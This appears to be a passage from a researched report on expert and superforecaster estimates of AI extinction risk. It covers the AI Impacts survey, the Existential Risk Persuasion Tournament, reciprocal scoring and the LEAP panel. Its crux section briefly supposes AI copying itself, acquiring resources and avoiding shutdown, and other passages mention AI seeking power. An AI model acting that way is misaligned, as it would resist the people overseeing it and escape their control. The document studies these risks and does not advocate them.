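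Of the people who answered anything, 95% finished the survey, so few of them could have quit at the extinction questions because they were unconcerned. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even in the worst case, in which all the missing answers came from the least worried people, Grace found that the medians she checked were still 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction.

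The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in employment, with people in industry only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Differences in response rates bias the results only if the groups also give different answers. Women were less likely to expect extremely good or bad outcomes, so their underrepresentation makes the results more extreme, but the effect is probably small because they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Respondents in academia and industry both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave 10%, compared with 5% for those with degrees from Europe or North America. Researchers with degrees from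 Asia were also less likely to respond, so a more representative sample would probably have been slightly more worried.

The most direct check concerns people with a special interest in the subject, who might have been keener to take part. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about it more gave 9%. Thinking about the problem may have made people more worried, or worried people may have thought about it more. (One table in the paper's appendix has 71% of the people who had thought more giving over 10% to an extremely bad outcome. The next table puts that group's median at 5%, so at least one of them must contain an error.)

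These checks make it unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5%, but they cannot show what the non-respondents believed. Public records show where people work and how often they are cited, but not whether they think talk of extinction is silly. Someone could also dislike the survey without having thought much about smarter-than-human machines, and the question about prior thought would not detect this bias. In 2024 the team gave people who declined to take part a link where they could say why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned harm they expected such research to do, such as drawing attention away from present problems. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

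### Criticisms of the questions, the sample and the funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The first question about catastrophe does make this assumption, but the other three refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". The first question also had the smallest share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the results.

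Dietterich also doubts that respondents did any careful risk analysis. Grace largely accepts this and describes the answers as rough estimates. She thinks they are still worth having because people often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. She also argues that governments already base policy on guesses about the future, usually without admitting it.

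Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objects that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or when. The question about losing control does include a cause, though a very broad one, and it had the highest median of the four, so specifying a cause would not necessarily lower the estimates. But van Erven is right that two respondents who both answer 5% may have quite different events in mind. Grace replied that extinction should have "at least one survey", alongside work on other concerns.

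Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the choice of venues, which left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Respondents from the old and new venues gave similar answers, but all six venues cover AI or machine learning in general, so this doesn't address her criticism. Mitchell also ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior people often do the same. The citation figures support her suspicion, but the effect on the results looks small. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among those who had spent 20 years or more in their field, 48% did.

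Other critics point to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its supporters regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone. She also notes that much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias, and that she has written at length against the case for AI causing extinction.

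Her reply addresses the suspicion that the team skewed the results, and outsiders can check the public, anonymized answers and full set of questions. Funding may still influence which topics get surveyed. A team with other backers might have asked four questions about unemployment and one about extinction, in which case the headlines would have been about jobs.

### Other groups, other questions

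Surveying a different group of experts can give a very different impression of expert opinion. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had posted AI papers on a public preprint server, and published the results first as *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and then in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). AAAI (2025) collected opinions from its own community for a report on the future of the field. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, covers people who attended a summit on existential risk. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about 2035, and Brandt and Segal report the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

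| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 authors at six AI venues | Probability of extinction or similar from AI | Median 5% or 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 of 99,516 authors of AI preprints | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| AAAI, 2024–25 | 475 people, mostly academics | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
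| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| CFR, 2026 | 350 foreign policy experts | How will AI and its governance look in 2035? | Over 80% expect fragmented governance |

The safety leaders' median is five times the usual AI Impacts figure, and the lowest answer any of them gave was 5%. Selection explains much of this, as the organizers acknowledge. People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it or attend summits about it. A commenter complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had then given them memos promoting those ideas. An organizer conceded that the memos had an effect but thought it was small, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

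The safety leaders' question also differed in that it did not mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of their probability to dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily be bad.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their single top worry about AI, and present the 3% who named existential risk as a corrective to the attention it receives. But a researcher who worries most about misinformation can also think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, so the two surveys do not contradict each other. Misinformation was a leading concern in both. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.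 When O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of possible harms, disinformation was among the three that researchers chose most often. The 3% also leaves out most of those who wrote about keeping AI under human control, because the team put "alignment and control" in a separate category, with 4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues used a broader sample than AI Impacts, including people from other sciences who apply AI tools, but non-response is a bigger problem. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace puts it at 4%, counting only the answers that the team analyzed. The comparable figures for AI Impacts are about 18% and 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. They also asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. Of their respondents,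 51% agreed and 24% disagreed, which supports Dietterich's point that many researchers do not take HLMI for granted.

People often cite the AAAI result as a reason to doubt early dates, but it concerns the route to AGI rather than its date. Someone could think that scaling up current methods will fail and still expect new methods to succeed by 2047. The sample also matters, because about 20% of respondents were students and 19% worked in corporate research, so few can have come from the companies doing the scaling. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% were from North America.

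Brandt and Segal report that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for better governance, but that figure does not measure how likely they thought such an accident was. Brandt and Segal's summary of the results includes no probability of extinction and no response rate.

A survey of 111 national security professionals comes closer to measuring risk. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Of the respondents, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above their threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Each person chose their own threshold, so someone who would tolerate a 1% risk and someone who would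 tolerate 20% could both be among the 61% while holding very different views of the danger.

Similar groups of researchers can give different answers to nearly the same question. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts used in 2022. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part. They used the same five outcomes for HLMI as AI Impacts, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it.

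## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts against superforecasters

The AI Impacts survey took respondents about 15 minutes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a much slower method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast and argued from June to October. The tournament covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half the participants were experts on those subjects and the rest were superforecasters. Discussion did not bring the two groups together, although the institute had expected it to, as Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

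### Who took part and what they did

The Forecasting Research Institute's posts give different sizes for the two groups. In a post on AI risk, the institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Morris gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as does Bridget Williams in another of the institute's posts. Morris and Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters, more than the first post's total of 80, answered the question about extinction from AI by 2100.

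Only 29 AI experts answered that question, so the 3% is the view of a small group. The group was also unusual, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a fraction of the participants.

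Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more willing to accept arguments about extinction. That is a guess, but 29 volunteers are still a weak basis for claims about AI experts in general.

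The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. In the third stage, the institute merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's work, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Every team wrote a wiki with the best argument for its median forecast, the reasons someone might go higher or lower, and the points its members could not settle.

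There were prizes for accurate forecasts of nearer events, for reasons that persuaded other participants, and for predicting what other participants would say. A "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
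| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

(The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in those fields.)

In percentage points, the gap between experts and superforecasters was largest for AI, but the relative gap was similar for nuclear war. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to have little to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons.

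The superforecasters were optimistic partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive soon. When the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070, their median for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the experts' median without that assumption. Even so, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

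### Reciprocal scoring

The Brier score is of little use for a question about 2100. Nobody can pay out a prize until then, and nobody will collect it if humanity is extinct. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) points out that survival would not settle the argument either. If people are still around in 2101, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% will score about 0.00001, both of which are excellent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good short-term stand-ins for such outcomes are hard to find.

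Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict each other. The method works like this:

1. The organizer recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two groups that do not communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same question, knowing that the target is the other group's median.
3. The organizer calculates both medians as soon as the forecasts are in.
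4. Each person's prize shrinks with the square of the distance between their forecast and the other group's median.

Predictions of the other group's median can be scored without waiting for the event. If that median is 4%, someone who said 5% missed by one percentage point and someone who said 10% missed by six. Errors are squared, so the penalty for 10% is 36 times as large.

The idea is that if you expect the other group to research the question carefully, you can best predict its answer by doing the same. The incentive to do careful research depends on that expectation. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win money only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If all three say zero, they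 all win, and none gains by doing more work.

The lazy answer stops working if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always models the problem. They then have to match her, which they can only do by modeling the problem too. This assumes that everyone who models the problem will arrive at the same number.

A more general version gives each forecaster the payoff

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f is the person's forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts and C(e) is the cost of effort. The weight α measures how much the person cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for matching others. The forecast with the highest expected payoff is a weighted average of what the person expects the truth to be and what they expect others to say:

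f = (αE[θ] + πE[f̄]) / (α + π)

If everyone has independent information that is right on average, a person's own estimate is their best guess at both θ and f̄, so they should report it.

The result changes if both groups share an error. Suppose everyone's information is too high by the same amount, b, and nobody knows it. They all report numbers that are too high, match each other and collect their prizes. Now suppose one forecaster discovers the error. If the shared information points to x, the formula tells her to report

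x − αb / (α + π)

If she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, she corrects a tenth of the error, and she would correct even less if the prize were bigger. Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, which is evidence of accuracy only when people's mistakes are largely independent.

To address this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting people with strong records, so that neither group has reason to expect the other to be biased. They also recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help much less with an assumption that everyone shares, such as that AI is mostly hype.

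Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with questions about the weather, oil prices, COVID-19 cases and similar topics, with answers due at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for good Brier scores, people in the second could win $100 for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and people in the control group entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. On the main measure, the standardized median error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group, where lower is better. Brier scoring did slightly better on a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts.

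This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to try, but much weaker evidence that the method works for forecasts about 2100. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes a few weeks away, so the people predicting their forecasts had a target tied to real results. No group's forecasts about extinction are tied to results in this way.

In the XPT, participants gave their own probabilities and separately predicted what others would say. This removed the incentive to hide an unpopular opinion, but it also meant that no prize directly rewarded the accuracy of the 0.38% and 3% estimates. People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' answers best, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088%.

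*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This is weak evidence for the skeptics' view of the risk, because a skeptic in a mostly skeptical crowd can predict the crowd well just by assuming that other people share their view. Someone with an unusual view needs to know more about the others to do equally well, whether or not the view is correct.

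### Why the debate changed so little

Participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much in October as they had in June. When the institute followed up with a few of them in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most had not changed their minds.

The format may be partly to blame. McCluskey thought the organizers had spread the arguments too thinly over 59 questions, when a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability, mattered most. He also met superforecasters who dismissed recent progress as the same hype that had disappointed people before, and he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed. Another participant commented on the announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. They had about a dozen teammates, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames.

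Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation in their 2025 article. If participants had weighed the evidence impartially, their forecasts should have moved closer together over the four months. The lack of movement makes more sense if they were seeking support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so because nobody would prove them wrong for decades. Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation. The same pattern would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes late.

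### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, this time on AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts.

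Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated in writing and on video calls, and showed that they could summarize each other's arguments well. It is therefore harder to attribute the skeptics' views to a lack of engagement with the case for AI risk, as some critics of the XPT had done with the superforecasters' views.

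Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

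Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. In one illustration from Rosenberg and colleagues, a person who puts the risk at 25% gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, must still be 25, because someone who expects their estimate to change on average should change it now. A crux is more useful the further the estimate would move in each case.

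One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates by an expected 5% or so, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The skeptics would have raised their estimate roughly tenfold, to 1%, after such a finding. But they thought the finding had only about a 1% chance of happening, so they did not expect the answer to change their estimate much. The concerned group would have worried less if years went by without such a finding.

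Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The skeptics cared more about whether lethal technologies appeared or AI was shown to seek power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects were a poor crux, though they are a favorite topic in public arguments about AI. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds.

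All of this depends on people predicting how they would react to evidence they had not seen, and they may be bad at that. The 5% figure is therefore a rough guide to how much the disagreement would shrink by 2030.

The two groups agreed much more on the long-term questions. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. This question covered both a longer period and more kinds of harm than the question about harm by 2100, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the agreement.

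Timing was clearly part of the disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point gives a forecast that anyone can check in 2030, which helps explain why the search for cruxes found so little.

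### Five percent or one in 15 million

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute instead asked people to fill in X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing someone during their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

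The median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The odds format and the examples of rare events were introduced together. People may think of smaller chances when they see odds than when they see percentages, or they may have picked a number near those given in the lightning and newborn examples. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed separating these effects by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group odds for common events, such as rolling a five.

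People probably didn't hold either belief before they were asked, since the public's answers to related questions were inconsistent. Williams reports that the median respondent expected humanity to die out in 2500 but also expected only 9 billion more births. At today's rate of about 130 million a year, 9 billion births would take around 70 years.

A date of 2500 fits 5% far better than it fits 1 in 15 million. If the yearly risk is constant, an even chance of extinction by 2500 implies about an 11% chance by 2100, while a 1 in 15 million chance by 2100 implies that the risk would take hundreds of millions of years to reach 50%. But the date may be no more reliable than the percentage. A commenter on Williams's post suspected that people had just imagined an extinction and guessed when it might happen.

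The comparison between risks, however, changed little with the format. The public rated extinction from AI 40% as likely as extinction from any cause when answering in percentages, and half as likely when answering in odds. People seem to have had some idea of how much of the extinction risk comes from AI, but no number in mind for the risk itself.

Morris says people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then overestimate them. Experts and superforecasters may be less prone to this because they had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, so the percentage format did not stop them from giving very low answers. Still, the institute ran the odds experiment only on the public. The materials for the AI question also listed seven earlier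 estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, the same as the AI Impacts median. That could have pulled some people's answers toward 5%.

### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. (The institute's count of 172 presumably treats each date in a question separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares them with the forecasts from 2022. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

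| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, the Brier scores are:

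- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did very badly, though the experts did slightly better. If AI had not reached the gold standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. The experts risked a slightly worse score by giving a higher probability, and they ended up with a better one. They were also more accurate on the three benchmarks.

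Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One reason is that the experts, who were more accurate on AI, were less accurate on green technology. They had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on these questions in both fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

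Superforecasters and experts both did far better than the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below those of the median participant. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though a forecast of no change is very unlikely to have done well on AI benchmarks.

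Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, which was much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results so far give little indication of whether 0.38% or 3% is nearer the truth. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI. Morris had also noted that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short term while disagreeing about extinction, and questions on which both groups expect the same result can't help decide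 which group is right.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83, close to their scores on the Olympiad question.

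## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: repeated forecasts and a corrected headline

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected almost all its forecasts during a few months of 2022. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people a new survey about once a month. The institute plans to continue until at least 2028. It calls each survey a wave, and Wave 10 closed in July 2026.

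### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the team listed highly cited computer scientists, economists, people who build AI models, and researchers at policy organizations. Invitees could also recommend others. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. Twenty of the industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

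The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more attentive than the average citizen.

Of the 4,013 experts on the lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. That is about half the response rate of the AI Impacts survey, although LEAP requires much more of people's time. The other 59 experts on the panel presumably joined on someone's recommendation.

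To reduce non-response bias, the team weighted the answers, as opinion pollsters do. For example, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. If the team adjusted only for this difference, each of these respondents would count as 14/28, or half a person, and everyone else as 86/72, or about 1.2 people. Employees of the top AI laboratories were underrepresented, making up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, so by the same method each would count as 2.25 people. In practice the team adjusted for seven characteristics together, and the main results barely changed. However, weighting can correct only for recorded differences, and nobody knows what the experts who didn't respond think about AI.

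### What a wave asks

In each wave, forecasters answer five or six questions. For some they give a probability, and for others they estimate a quantity and their uncertainty about it, usually as 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The median expert's percentiles for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. An expert who gave those answers would see a one-in-four chance that the share will be 9% or less and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%.

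The institute supplies background data with each question, which can affect the answers. For the question on work hours, the respondents saw a current figure of 2%. The researchers who produced that figure later revised their work, and the institute took 4.1% from the new version. The institute's abstract therefore describes the 18% forecast as roughly four times the current level, but it is nine times the figure the respondents saw. Some would probably have given higher forecasts if they had seen 4.1%.

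Experts earn $2,000 a year for completing every survey, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. Participants can also win prizes for accuracy once the answers are known. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. The best explanations win prizes, and the institute keeps the judging criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their writing to them. The explanations sometimes show that panelists who gave different numbers were forecasting different events. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of sales of recently approved US drugs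 in 2040. Many of those with high forecasts counted any drug that machine learning had helped to find, while some with low forecasts doubted that such narrow tools should count.

### Why ask the same people again

When a survey questions new people each time, its average can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people rate AI's future importance on a ten-point scale. Half say 7 and half say 9, so the average is 8. If 20 of the people who said 7 drop out, the average of the remaining 80 is 8.25.

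Dropout of this kind is a concern for LEAP, because the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. But the Forecasting Research Institute can compare each person's answers across waves. In Wave 1, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Wave 8 repeated the question in spring 2026, and the institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both waves.

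The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' rise is smaller than the 0.25 that dropout alone produced in the example above, so a comparison of two separate samples could easily have hidden it or shown a rise that hadn't happened. Of the individual forecasts, 74% stayed within one point of the earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. The averages alone would not have shown that some people had lowered their forecasts.

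Repeated questioning also has drawbacks. People who stay on a panel for nine months may be unusually interested in the subject. The institute publishes results while the panel is running, so panelists can compare their forecasts with the group's and may drift toward the group.

### The 23% that was not a probability

The institute released its first LEAP report in November 2025. One of its main findings was that experts expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. As its first evidence, the report cited the average expert's forecast of a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The press repeated this contrast. Gizmodo reported that, according to the institute, superintelligent AI would take much longer than its promoters had promised.

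The panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was the expected share of votes for rapid progress, not its probability. Similarly, a candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote in an election may have a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist thinks progress will turn out to be rapid with probability q. If it does, a share a of the panel will choose "rapid". If it does not, a share b will choose it anyway, because people judge the same events differently. The share the panelist should expect is

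s = qa + (1 − q)b

and therefore

q = (s − b) / (a − b)

A forecast of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about AI:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

In the first row, the vote share equals the probability because the panel is unanimous and always right. An ordinary amount of disagreement is enough to make the two differ, as they do in the other rows.

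Even the formula assumes that panelists gave an average over the possible outcomes. Giving the average is the best strategy here, since the institute scores these answers by squared error, but panelists could also naturally read the question as asking for the most likely outcome. For example, a panelist might see a 51% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of no progress at all. The average share choosing "rapid" would then be 51%, while the most likely share would be 100%.

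Readers raised the problem online within two weeks of the release. They argued that many panelists had probably answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. The question and its three scenarios ran to more than three pages, so panelists could easily lose track of what they were supposed to estimate. The institute's researchers had described the question in more than one way, and had dropped another question, about AI in schools, because so many people misunderstood it.

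The authors defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, with no outside fact to settle it. Counting the panel's votes gives a definite answer, so the institute can score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. One author gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens, and said it is still useful to ask him what his colleagues will say. The same author added that the problem had no large effect on the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings.

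These are good reasons to ask about the panel's votes, but they do not justify reporting the answer as a probability. The critics proposed asking an unscored question about the panelist's own belief alongside a scored one about the panel. The institute had done much the same in its 2022 tournament, where participants gave their own probabilities and separately predicted other people's.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Copies with the original wording are still online. The new sentence accurately describes what the institute asked, but no correction can establish which question each panelist had in mind.

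Later answers allow a rough check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, in which panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The overall figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), was 0.3%. If moderate progress carries a risk somewhere between the other two, the chance of rapid progress can be at most

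(0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 24%

The figures for 2050 are 1%, 5% and 2% overall, which give an upper limit of 25%. So experts may well have thought rapid progress unlikely, as the original report claimed. But this calculation treats rounded medians as if they were one person's beliefs, and the true figure could be lower than the limit, such as 10%.

### Was the "slow" scenario already fast?

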